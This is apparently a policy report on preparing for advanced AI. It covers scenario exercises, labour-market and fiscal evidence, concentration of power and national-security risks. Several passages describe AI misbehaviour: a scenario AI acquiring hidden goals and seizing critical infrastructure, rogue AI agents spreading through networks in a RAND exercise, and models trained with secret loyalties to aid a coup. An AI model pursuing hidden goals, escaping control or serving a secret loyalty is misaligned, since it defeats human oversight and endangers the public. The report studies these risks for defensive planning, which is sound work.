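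In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually every mental task from 2029. The American government and the leading companies jointly control the best systems and are racing China. The leading AI developed hidden goals during training, but officials dismiss the warnings, and it gains control of critical systems.

Pairing scenarios that assume the same AI capability is the best feature of this design. Unlike a forecast of when AI will reach that capability, comparing Augmented Growth with Transformation Economy shows officials that the same AI might produce a boom or mass unemployment, depending on who owns it and how firms use it.

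### Putting the scenarios to officials

The Government Office for Science gives officials questions to ask of each scenario. How would their team meet its objectives in this future, and what would become easier or harder? What could the team measure to tell whether this future was approaching? Where would its plan fail? Which future would be best for the UK, and is the team's own proposal making a particular future more likely? Officials should also consider how someone in another country would read the scenario.

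The office recommends three kinds of exercise. In backcasting, officials describe a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In stress testing, they run one policy through all five scenarios and look for changes that would help in several of them. They can also add a shock, such as the failure of a policy they were counting on. For example, the government and the leading companies might agree on safety checks and then find that nobody can test a general system for every possible use.

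The Department of Health and Social Care adapted three of the scenarios: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It extended each further into the future and interviewed clinicians, regulators and academics about the results. It dropped the two slower scenarios because it assumed that advanced AI would arrive and wanted to know how the health system would use it.

That choice made the exercise more focused but also a weaker test of the department's plans. In Slow Burn, public opposition deters some uses of AI in health care, so a hospital plan that relies on AI to make up for a staff shortage would probably fail. The department can't find that out from three scenarios in which AI is both capable and widely used.

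### The OECD's trajectories and a single story

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, held an expert discussion on AI's future in October 2022 and later formed an Expert Group on AI Futures. According to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024), members commented on a draft survey about AI's future benefits, risks and solutions, and then discussed the early results. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

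The OECD (2024) reports that its group also described futures it wanted and futures it feared, and used scenario exercises to look for actions that would lead towards the good ones. The group started partly from what it valued, whereas the British officials started from what they didn't know. The OECD approach makes it easier to agree on a goal, but members may spend less time on futures that are neither good nor bad.

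A later paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), presents four scenarios that vary mainly in how fast AI improves, from stalled to accelerated progress. The scenarios draw on expert opinion and the OECD's trial indicators of AI capability, and the work fed into the International AI Safety Report 2026. A set built around one factor is easy to explain and compare with evidence, but each government has to work out for itself who would control the AI and how many people would use it.

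The British and OECD scenarios cover a similar range of capability, but this only weakly supports either set, because Hobbs was one of the outside experts who advised on the British scenarios, and the British officials cite the OECD paper.

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, instead follows one path in great detail until late 2027, when the story splits into two endings. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the timing is roughly their mode, the single most likely date for AGI, and that their medians are somewhat later. The two can differ because a forecaster may think 2027 is more likely than any other year and still put the chance of AGI by then below half.

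A story this specific lets readers find the step at which they stop believing it and lets others check its accuracy later. Kokotajlo also wrote a scenario in 2021 that, by the project's own account, correctly included chatbots, training runs costing $100 million and American limits on chip exports. But a department that tested its plans only against *AI 2027* would not learn what to do if progress slowed.

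*Advanced AI possible futures*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, combines the two approaches by giving each of several scenarios two endings. In one scenario, Plateau, models still make basic reasoning mistakes in 2026. That already looks wrong, though a plateau could still begin later. The more details writers tie to specific dates, the sooner they have to revise them.

### Officials in a simulated crisis

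In a tabletop exercise, players take the roles of officials and decide what to do as a crisis unfolds. In spring 2025, for example, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a day-long workshop with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, summarises the results. When a central office co-hosts, it brings the discussion close to the people who would coordinate a response.

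RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs the largest known series of exercises. By autumn 2025 it had run 52, using nine scenarios, according to Girven, a RAND researcher. He counted more than 1,400 hours of play across all participants, which works out at 13 or 14 people in each two-hour session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, an undated web page, puts the total in the hundreds.

In a typical session, 10 to 16 players act as the senior committee that advises the President on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months from now, and the players should assume that little else has changed. An expert briefs them, they discuss options prepared by their fictional staff, and they recommend a response. In a second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse. Analysts then search the notes for the judgements the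 advice depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans that should already have existed.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same crisis exercise. In the scenario, somebody has hijacked self-driving vehicles, drones, and water and power systems, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that AI agents are responsible, that nobody controls them, and that they are spreading through networks worldwide.

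In the first turn, the response players wanted depended on who was to blame. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for war, perhaps by moving forces towards Taiwan. If an AI had escaped, they wanted China's help to close down networks quickly. The United States could hardly do both, so players asked for a way to trace such attacks fast. They also looked for measures that would help regardless of who was responsible, such as stronger cyberdefences for infrastructure and the isolation of suspect data centres.

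The finding about blame is convincing because the two responses would conflict whatever the players believed about AI. The exercise is weaker evidence of what a real cabinet would do, because only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 7 of those had served at the most senior level. In one run, 9 of the 12 players were junior analysts.

RAND has published results from other scenarios too. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six groups that were told China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within a year. In the scenario, an American company then claimed to have reached AGI and asked for the government's support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises, with 119 participants, about a biological threat. Among other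 things, the participants wanted better biological surveillance and early warning.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a different crisis, played by senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 players acted as cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using an AI model for cyberattacks, and the players' own government had funded the model's developer. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model, so putting pressure on the first developer no longer helped.

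The officials spent much of their time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, and concluded that governments should agree on triggers beforehand. This is some of the best evidence from any of these exercises because it comes from how senior officials behaved as well as what they thought. They also found that they had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. A government could fix both problems before a crisis at modest cost.

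*Intelligence Rising* is a longer game in which teams play governments and AI companies that compete to build radically transformative AI. Its designers began with a free-form exercise in 2018 and gave it firmer rules in 2019. The players' own choices can cause a crisis, whereas RAND's players respond to a prewritten one.

The three lead facilitators later reviewed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. They found that races between teams made the world less stable, and that teams often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, since a team can lose its lead to theft. An independent interviewer used a structured process to collect the facilitators' views, but these are the impressions of people who ran the game. The game's rules also determine how much a team gains by racing.

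### Persuasive stories and missing futures

Adding detail to a story makes it less likely to come true, because more things have to happen, but often makes it more believable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations, and a second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though an invasion of Poland was only one of the events that could lead to a break.

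Take-Off needs at least five things to happen. AI has to surpass experts at nearly everything by 2030, the US government has to take joint control of the leading companies, the best system has to acquire hidden goals, officials have to dismiss the warnings, and the system has to gain control of critical infrastructure. If each step had a 60% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole scenario would have a chance of 0.6⁵, or about 8%. A reader who finds every step plausible may well estimate a much higher chance.

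The 8% covers only one of the many ways people could lose control of AI. An advisory group should therefore give probabilities for single events, such as AI surpassing experts by 2030, rather than for whole scenarios. The Government Office for Science gave no probabilities for its scenarios, which avoids false precision but leaves readers free to assume their own.

Another weakness of exercises is that players respond to what the designers tell them. Smith and colleagues deliberately chose a crisis about loss of control and confirmed in the second turn that AI agents were responsible. As one would expect, players then wanted a plan for dealing with rogue AI. RAND paid for the work partly with gifts, some from donors who also fund work on AI risk, though it says donors have no influence over its findings.

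Players also bring their own opinions. In the Two Moonshots exercise, Predd and colleagues found that players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. The exercise showed that the two groups were divided over whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage, but it didn't settle which group was right.

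RAND could measure the effect of its briefings by giving groups different endings. Half might learn that a criminal gang had carried out the attack, and the other half that an AI had. A capability that both halves asked for would be worth having either way, but the value of one that only one half wanted would depend on how likely that half's version of the crisis was.

Even a careful set of scenarios can leave out what actually happens. In 2023 the British officials set the low end of their capability scale at AI that improved gradually and only responded to requests, under human supervision. By June 2026 the same office reported that AI systems already worked with high autonomy. The low end of the scale was out of date about fourteen months after the first set was published.

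No scenario in the 2026 set contains very capable AI that organisations are slow to use: wherever capability scores 3 or more, adoption scores at least 4. People who think AI will spread gradually expect roughly that missing future. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that legal, organisational and cultural barriers could produce it, but didn't write a scenario for it. A department would have to add a sixth scenario to find out whether its plans depend on quick adoption.

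### Do they improve decisions?

Defenders of scenarios reply that a scenario can be useful even if it never comes true. A school fire drill can reveal a locked door, which is worth discovering even if the school never burns. Similarly, the European officials needed agreed triggers whether or not criminals ever misuse a model their government funded.

This is a good defence when the remedy is cheap, but a much weaker one when the remedy costs billions, because a government can't prepare fully for every imaginable future. Officials then have to consider how likely each future is, or use methods for choosing a policy when the probabilities are in dispute. A plan that passes a test against five scenarios may also still fail in a sixth.

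Research on the effect of scenarios is mixed. The political scientist Philip Tetlock found that working through detailed scenarios opened experts to more possibilities but made their probability estimates less coherent. Each scenario made its own outcome seem likelier, and the experts didn't lower their estimates for competing outcomes to match, so the probabilities added up to more than 100%.

The evidence for role play is more encouraging. Kesten Green, who studies forecasting, gave people disguised descriptions of real conflicts, such as a pay dispute, and asked how each would end. Students who acted out the parts were right about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for game theorists who only read the descriptions. This suggests that an exercise could help officials predict how the Chinese government would respond to an offer, although it can't establish whether an AI system like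 the one in the exercise will ever exist.

The evidence on AI scenarios and exercises is mostly about how they are used. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across the British government have used its first set of AI scenarios to test policies, and that demand for them is regular. This shows that officials find the scenarios helpful, but not that officials made better decisions by using them. Girven describes RAND's notes as a growing body of evidence about how people reason under uncertainty, but the notes don't compare participants with officials who never took part.

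An advisory group could make that comparison itself. It could divide 30 officials at random, have half play a two-hour exercise, and give the other half two hours to study a written briefing on the same crisis. Each official would then write a response plan for a different crisis, and outside experts would grade the plans without knowing who had played. If the players' plans were no better, the group could send out the briefing instead of holding the exercise.

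## Questions about work, growth, public money and the concentration of power

The British scenarios for 2030 range from stable employment to an economy in which only half of the workers who lose their jobs to AI find new ones. An advisory group can work out what would cause each outcome and check whether those causes are already present, though it can't know which outcome will happen. It also has to look beyond the job market, because most federal revenue depends on people's earnings and governments have more reason to listen to people whose work they need.

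### Is AI reducing employment, and whose?

AI can displace workers by doing tasks firms used to pay them to do. It can also augment them, for example by helping a support agent answer twice as many customers. And it can create new tasks, such as checking the work of AI agents.

Augmentation doesn't always protect jobs. If each support agent handles twice as many enquiries and the total number of enquiries stays the same, the firm needs half as many agents. If the lower cost leads the firm to offer support to far more customers, it may need more agents than before.

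The best-known evidence of possible displacement comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026, at firms that used the payroll company ADP throughout. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or do. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

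Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, so there is no sign of mass displacement. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly as an aid, as one would expect if AI were part of the cause.

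Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap between exposed and other jobs. Some of the gap predates ChatGPT, it shrinks once they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) called the diagnosis in an earlier version of the paper flawed. The gap has since widened, from 15% in July 2025 to 19%, even though interest rates, another possible cause, peaked long ago.

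Remote work is a more serious rival explanation. Many of the jobs that AI can do can also be done from home, and managers may hesitate to hire beginners they can't train in person. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements. When they considered each factor separately, a large increase in exposure to AI or to remote work predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in junior workers' share of new hires by 2025. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's remote-work data in their own analysis and still found a gap. Neither result refutes the other, because Lambert and Schindler measured the share of hires, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured the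 number employed.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in unemployment among new graduates, who should be struggling most if employers have stopped hiring beginners. They used the government's monthly household survey to study people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. Because this group's unemployment always rises in summer, they compared June to August 2026 with earlier summers. Unemployment also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion.

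Both findings can be right. A graduate who fails to find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop, which reduces employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. The survey also reaches fairly few recent graduates each month, so a small increase in their unemployment could go unnoticed. A group would learn more by asking what kind of first job graduates get and what it pays.

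The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has risen over three years for young workers with and without degrees, and concludes that AI probably isn't the main cause. This is good evidence of a broader problem, but AI could still be making things worse in particular jobs. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports on a study of more than 21,000 US firms by Ramp and Revelio Labs, which found that the number of entry-level staff at the biggest AI spenders grew by 12% in the two years after they adopted AI. But a thriving firm can afford both AI subscriptions and new staff, so the AI may not have caused the hiring.

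An experiment can avoid that problem, but it only measures what managers say they would do. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. The economists randomly described the work as either routine, such as maintaining data, or requiring judgement, such as preparing advice for individual customers. Managers were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner when the work required judgement. The managers also expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, more for beginners than for experienced staff.

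Many beginners learn their profession by doing routine tasks. Each firm can save money by leaving the training to others, but if all firms do this, they will eventually run short of experienced people. That gives a government a reason to subsidise training even if total employment does not fall.

New tasks are the hardest effect to see early. David Autor and colleagues estimated in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60% of American workers in 2018 were in specialities that had appeared since 1940, and nobody in 1940 could have listed them. Some of the new work may be at firms that don't exist yet. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation, using American data since 1978 to separate employment at existing firms from employment at firms that entered later. A panel that follows the same firms, like the main ADP sample, would miss jobs at the later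 entrants. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their result holds when they let firms enter and leave, but that ADP's clients may not fully reflect new businesses.

Workers may also change what they do without changing jobs. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that since language models arrived, switching activities within a job has become noticeably more common among workers with high AI exposure and adoption, relative to other workers. These workers' chances of finding a job or moving to another one have fallen further than other people's.

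Software development is the best place to study augmentation because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, before AI tools had spread as widely. Developers who used everything from autocomplete to autonomous agents made 180% more commits, which are saved sets of changes to code, but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but people's total use of new apps did not rise.

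The economists attribute the difference to the people who still have to review code and decide what to publish. This is reassuring for programmers worried about their jobs, at least until AI can do that work too, but less encouraging for anyone who expects rapid economic growth from AI.

### Could AI make growth explosive?

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, a period that included the spread of electricity, cars and computers. Writers on AI often call growth explosive if the whole economy grows by 30% a year, which would double its size in less than three years.

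The case for explosive growth starts from how quickly an economy could add AI workers. A country needs more than twenty years to raise and educate a researcher, but it could copy an AI researcher as fast as it could build computers to run one. The AI workers would produce goods and ideas, some of which would go into building computers to run more AI workers. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments. They found explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly substitute for human labour, but thought that high confidence was unwarranted.

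The main argument against it is that production depends on its slowest essential step. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. A value below 1 means that one input mostly can't replace the other, as wheels can't replace a car's engine. Demirer and colleagues estimate that in software, σ is 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort needed at the next.

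Suppose that output Y depends on work by AI, X, and work by people, H, with equal weights (an invented figure):

Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

If X and H both start at 1, so does Y. The table shows how Y changes when AI does more and people do the same amount as before.

| Work by AI | Output if σ = 0.25 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.21 | 1.46 |
| 10 times as much | 1.26 | 4.33 |
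| Unlimited | 1.26 | Unlimited |

At the elasticity estimated for software, even unlimited AI work raises output by only 26%, and most of that gain comes from the first doubling. Automating most tasks therefore makes the remaining ones more valuable, but they still limit output.

People who expect explosive growth reply that developers will automate the remaining tasks next. If agents learn to both write and review code, releases will no longer have to wait for human reviewers. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo argues that if computers could do all economically valuable work, which is how he defines AGI, the economy would eventually automate every task that holds back growth, and output would then grow with computing power. Some limits would remain even then, because clinical trials have to wait for patients to recover and power stations take years to build.

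Daron Acemoglu's estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) is far lower. He multiplies the share of tasks in the economy that AI will profitably affect within ten years, about 4.6%, by the average cost saving, about 14.4%. The result is a productivity gain of roughly 0.66% over the decade. A group can easily redo this calculation with higher numbers. If AI cut costs by 30% in 30% of tasks, the gain would be 9%, which is still less than 1% a year. However, Acemoglu took his cost savings from studies of early AI tools, and his method leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research, which is the main argument for higher estimates.

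The disagreement is largely about whether people will keep some essential tasks, and for how long. The economist Anton Korinek built three scenarios around that question in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023). He uses AGI to mean AI that can do every task a person can.

| Scenario | When AGI arrives | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Not in the foreseeable future | Keep rising |
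| Baseline | Within 20 years, by about 2043 | Rise at first, then collapse |
| Aggressive | Within 5 years, by about 2028 | Collapse much sooner |

Korinek and Donghyun Suh explain the mechanism in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by complexity and assume that AI automates the simpler ones first. Investment in machines and buildings raises wages by making people more productive at the tasks they keep. Automation lowers wages by pushing workers out of other tasks and into competition for those that remain. Wages rise as long as the effect of investment is larger. They can keep rising forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for AI. But if AI can eventually do every task, no firm will pay a person more than the computing power to do the same job would cost.

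Wages can also fall before AGI arrives if automation outpaces investment. A group that watched only for AGI could miss that decline.

The scenarios can be used to test policies. A two-year retraining course makes sense in the business-as-usual scenario, where a displaced bookkeeper can move into work that will last for decades. In the aggressive scenario, AI may be able to do the job she is training for before she finishes the course. Direct income support would help her in either case, but the government would have to pay for it while tax revenue from wages was falling.

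### How would the government replace taxes on work?

Economists divide national income Y into labour's share s, which goes to people for working, and the rest, which goes to the owners of companies, land and other capital. If the government taxes labour income at rate tL and capital income at rate tK, its revenue is

R = (tL × s + tK × (1 − s)) × Y

In an invented example, a government taxes labour income at 25% and capital income at 15%. If labour's share of national income is 0.6, the government collects 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4, or 21% of national income. If the share falls to 0.4, it collects 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.6, or 19%. National income would have to grow by about 10.5% (21 ÷ 19 ≈ 1.105) to make up the loss, which would take about five years at an ordinary growth rate of 2% a year.

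Economic growth may be enough to maintain government revenue even as workers' total earnings fall. If income grew by 10.5% while labour's share fell to 0.4, workers as a group would earn 26% less. At that share, the economy would have to grow by 50% to keep their total earnings unchanged. In the meantime, more people would probably claim unemployment and other benefits, so a government could run short of money even if its revenue held steady.

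The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Individual income taxes supplied about half of that, payroll taxes about a third, corporate income taxes about 9% and customs duties about 4%. Payroll taxes fall entirely on earnings. Most of individuals' taxable income also comes from work, but some comes from dividends, interest, business profits and the sale of shares. Somewhere between a third and five-sixths of federal revenue therefore depends on labour. A fall in wages would hit Social Security first, since payroll taxes pay for most of it.

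Taxes on profits from AI would replace some of the lost revenue, but perhaps only after a long delay. Americans pay no tax on gains on their shares until they sell, and if they die first, their heirs never pay income tax on those gains. Companies can also deduct the cost of most new equipment at once, so an AI company that keeps buying computers may report little taxable profit while it grows.

The obvious remedy is to tax capital more. In the example above, a rate of about 18.3% on capital would restore revenue to 21% of income. Critics usually object that companies would invest less or move their profits abroad, so the rate would have to be higher than that. A special tax on robots or AI would also require officials to decide which software counts, and it would discourage useful automation as well as other kinds.

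In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025), Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest relying more on consumption taxes at first. Someone who lives on dividends pays a sales tax just as a wage earner does. But poorer people spend a larger share of their income, so the tax falls more heavily on them unless the government compensates them. Korinek and Lockwood foresee a later stage in which AI systems use a growing share of what the economy produces. People's spending would then be too small a tax base, and the government would have to tax the AI systems.

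People disagree as much about how to distribute the money. A universal basic income would reach people whom a jobs programme misses, including parents and carers, and nobody would have to prove that they had lost a job to AI. But paying $1,000 a month to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, more than 60% of federal revenue in 2025. Critics also expect people to work less. In an OpenResearch trial whose results came out in 2024, 1,000 people on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. That reduction matters today, but it would matter much less in an economy that no longer needed most people's work.

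Other proposals would give the public part ownership of AI companies. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue, and a national fund could hold shares in AI companies in the same way. But a government that owned a large stake in those companies would lose money whenever it regulated them strictly, which might make it a worse regulator. It could also buy its shares at the top of a boom.

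In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits, such as those above 1% of the world's output, or more than $1 trillion a year. The promise costs little now because no company earns close to that much. But with a threshold that high, companies might never owe anything, even if AI put millions of people out of work. A company rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to avoid paying.

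### Who could rule without other people's help?

Dictators, generals and company owners all depend on people who can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. When a group of Soviet officials tried to seize power in August 1991, for example, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the parliament building in Moscow where the officials' opponents had gathered. The coup collapsed within three days. AI could weaken this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

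Wealth would become more concentrated through the falling labour share described above. The richest tenth of American households own almost nine-tenths of household-owned stock, so most of the income that shifted from wages to profits would go to them. A commander with enough autonomous weapons would need fewer soldiers. A government could likewise use AI to read every citizen's messages, a job that once took a large secret police force whose members might have had doubts about the work.

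*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways that one person or a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could build military and government AI systems that obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. Someone inside an AI company could train a model with a secret loyalty, which the model might pass on to later versions that it helps build. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computer systems better than anyone else could.

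Sceptics point out that coups almost never succeed in old, rich democracies. Plotters would also need more than software, since somebody has to guard buildings, run ports and persuade the public to obey. Robots that could do all this don't exist in large numbers, and rival agencies and companies would have AI of their own. But past coups failed partly because plotters needed so many helpers, and AI might reduce that need. The argument about robots is stronger than the historical one, but it depends on how fast armies buy them, and military rivalry gives armies a reason to hurry.

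People could also lose power without a coup. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments, companies and culture serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. Competition would push each company and state to replace people with cheaper AI. Companies and states would then have less reason to serve people, who would have less money and influence with which to object. Nobody would need to plan this, and each step might look sensible. For example, a city that used AI to answer complaints would save money but lose the clerks who noticed that one neighbourhood's complaints never got an answer.

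In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare the danger to the "resource curse". A government funded by oil revenue can neglect its people's education and health because it doesn't need their taxes, and one funded by taxes on a few AI companies might do the same.

One reply is that people don't need to be economically useful to have political power. Most pensioners don't work, yet few politicians dare to cut their pensions, and Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. These are fair examples, but pensioners live in societies that still need most adults to work. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which is, if anything, a reason to build the safeguards early.

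Another objection is that people with trustworthy AI advisers would notice that they were losing influence and do something about it. They might succeed if most people had advisers as good as those of the largest companies. But noticing a problem is often not enough. A company that sees the danger and keeps its human staff may lose business to one that replaces its staff with AI.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread over decades, with people remaining in control of it and much human work shifting towards supervising it. They also warn that a government trying to prevent concentrated power could create it by restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies. The evidence from software partly supports them, since people still review the code AI writes, but that evidence can't show whether they will keep doing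 so once AI reviews code better than they do.

To guard against a coup, Davidson and colleagues propose that governments require military AI to obey the law and refuse orders to help seize power. Governments would also buy AI from several developers, so that one secret loyalty could not spread through the whole state. Developers would let outsiders check their models for secret loyalties, protect the models from tampering by staff, and share the most powerful capabilities with more than one part of government. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure how much influence people still have, legally require human involvement in certain decisions, and tax AI revenue to keep wealth more widely spread.

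Some of these measures have drawbacks. An army that insists on human approval may react more slowly than its enemy, and every extra organisation with access to the best AI is another place criminals could steal it from. Checking military AI for hidden loyalties is much easier to recommend, because an honest government loses little by it.

The AI Futures working group listed concentration of power as a long-term risk in 2023 but gave no way to measure it. A successor group could measure it by counting the people whose refusal would stop an important action. For example, it could ask the Pentagon how many people must approve a change to an armed AI system's instructions, and whether they all report to the same official. If the number falls from forty to three over several years, Congress should know, even if each reduction made the system cheaper or faster.

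## Questions about security, loss of control and other states

AI that lets a general seize power with fewer soldiers could also help one country attack another. In March 2025 Jim Mitre, a vice president of RAND, told a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity that AGI posed five hard problems for national security. The subcommittee's chairman was Mike Rounds, who introduced his bill for an AGI committee at the Pentagon four months later. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, gave the problems short names:

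1. **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly give the first country to get it a decisive weapon.
2. **Systemic shifts.** AGI might change what makes a country powerful.
3. **Empowered nonexperts.** AGI might teach people without training to build dangerous weapons.
4. **Artificial entities.** AGI might act independently enough to count as an actor in world affairs.
5. **Instability.** The race to build AGI might itself lead to conflict.

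A remedy for one problem can make another worse. For example, restricting the best AI to a few guarded laboratories would keep it from terrorists, but might lead a rival government to suspect that the laboratories were building a wonder weapon.

### Wonder weapons

Mitre asked the senators to imagine a company whose next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the best 1% of people. A government could use the model to search an enemy's networks for flaws, then exploit them all at once so that the enemy could not strike back through cyberspace.

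The best public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from public release so that hackers couldn't exploit it. The model was the first to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. But nobody was defending the simulated network, so the test doesn't show that the model could take over a well-guarded one.

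AGI might not provide such a weapon, mainly because a disabling first strike has to work almost everywhere. Suppose an enemy has 200 separate ways to retaliate and the attack has a 99% chance of disabling each. The chance of disabling all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The enemy might also respond with missiles, and could use its own AI to find and repair the flaws before the attack.

But a wonder weapon could start a war even if it never worked, because a government that thinks its rival is about to get a decisive weapon may attack while it still can. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several features of cyber conflict that reward haste: its weapons suit a first strike, surprise matters a great deal, and it is hard to give warning of an attack.

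### Systemic shifts

Mitre's second problem depends more on who uses AGI well than on who invents it. Britain sent the first tanks into battle in 1916, but Germany used tanks to overrun France in 1940. AGI could change several long-running military contests, such as the one between forces that hide and forces that search. If AI could pick out a submarine from the noise of the ocean, a country that relies on submarines to deter a nuclear attack would be much less safe.

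American forces are adopting today's AI quickly. In September, MeriTalk quoted Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, as saying that up to 2 million people a week use the Pentagon's AI platform, compared with perhaps 80,000 who used any AI before it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has also announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*. These are signs of adoption but not yet of military advantage, because an officer who has AI shorten an email counts as a user just like one who has it plan a division's supply.

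People who expect AI to spread gradually doubt that the balance of power will change soon. If they are right, preparing for AGI could be a distraction. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former Navy secretary, urges "vastly more effort" on absorbing the AI that already exists, without deferring to an uncertain future. His interviewer points out that the Pentagon has a limited number of people to prepare for both current and future AI. The steering committee has the same problem because its members also run the services that must absorb today's tools.

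### Empowered nonexperts

Mitre feared that AGI would act as a "malicious mentor", explaining each step in making a weapon to someone without training. He acknowledged that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how large that gap is. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks based on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus is not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to use AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

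| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because video is better than text at showing what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean.

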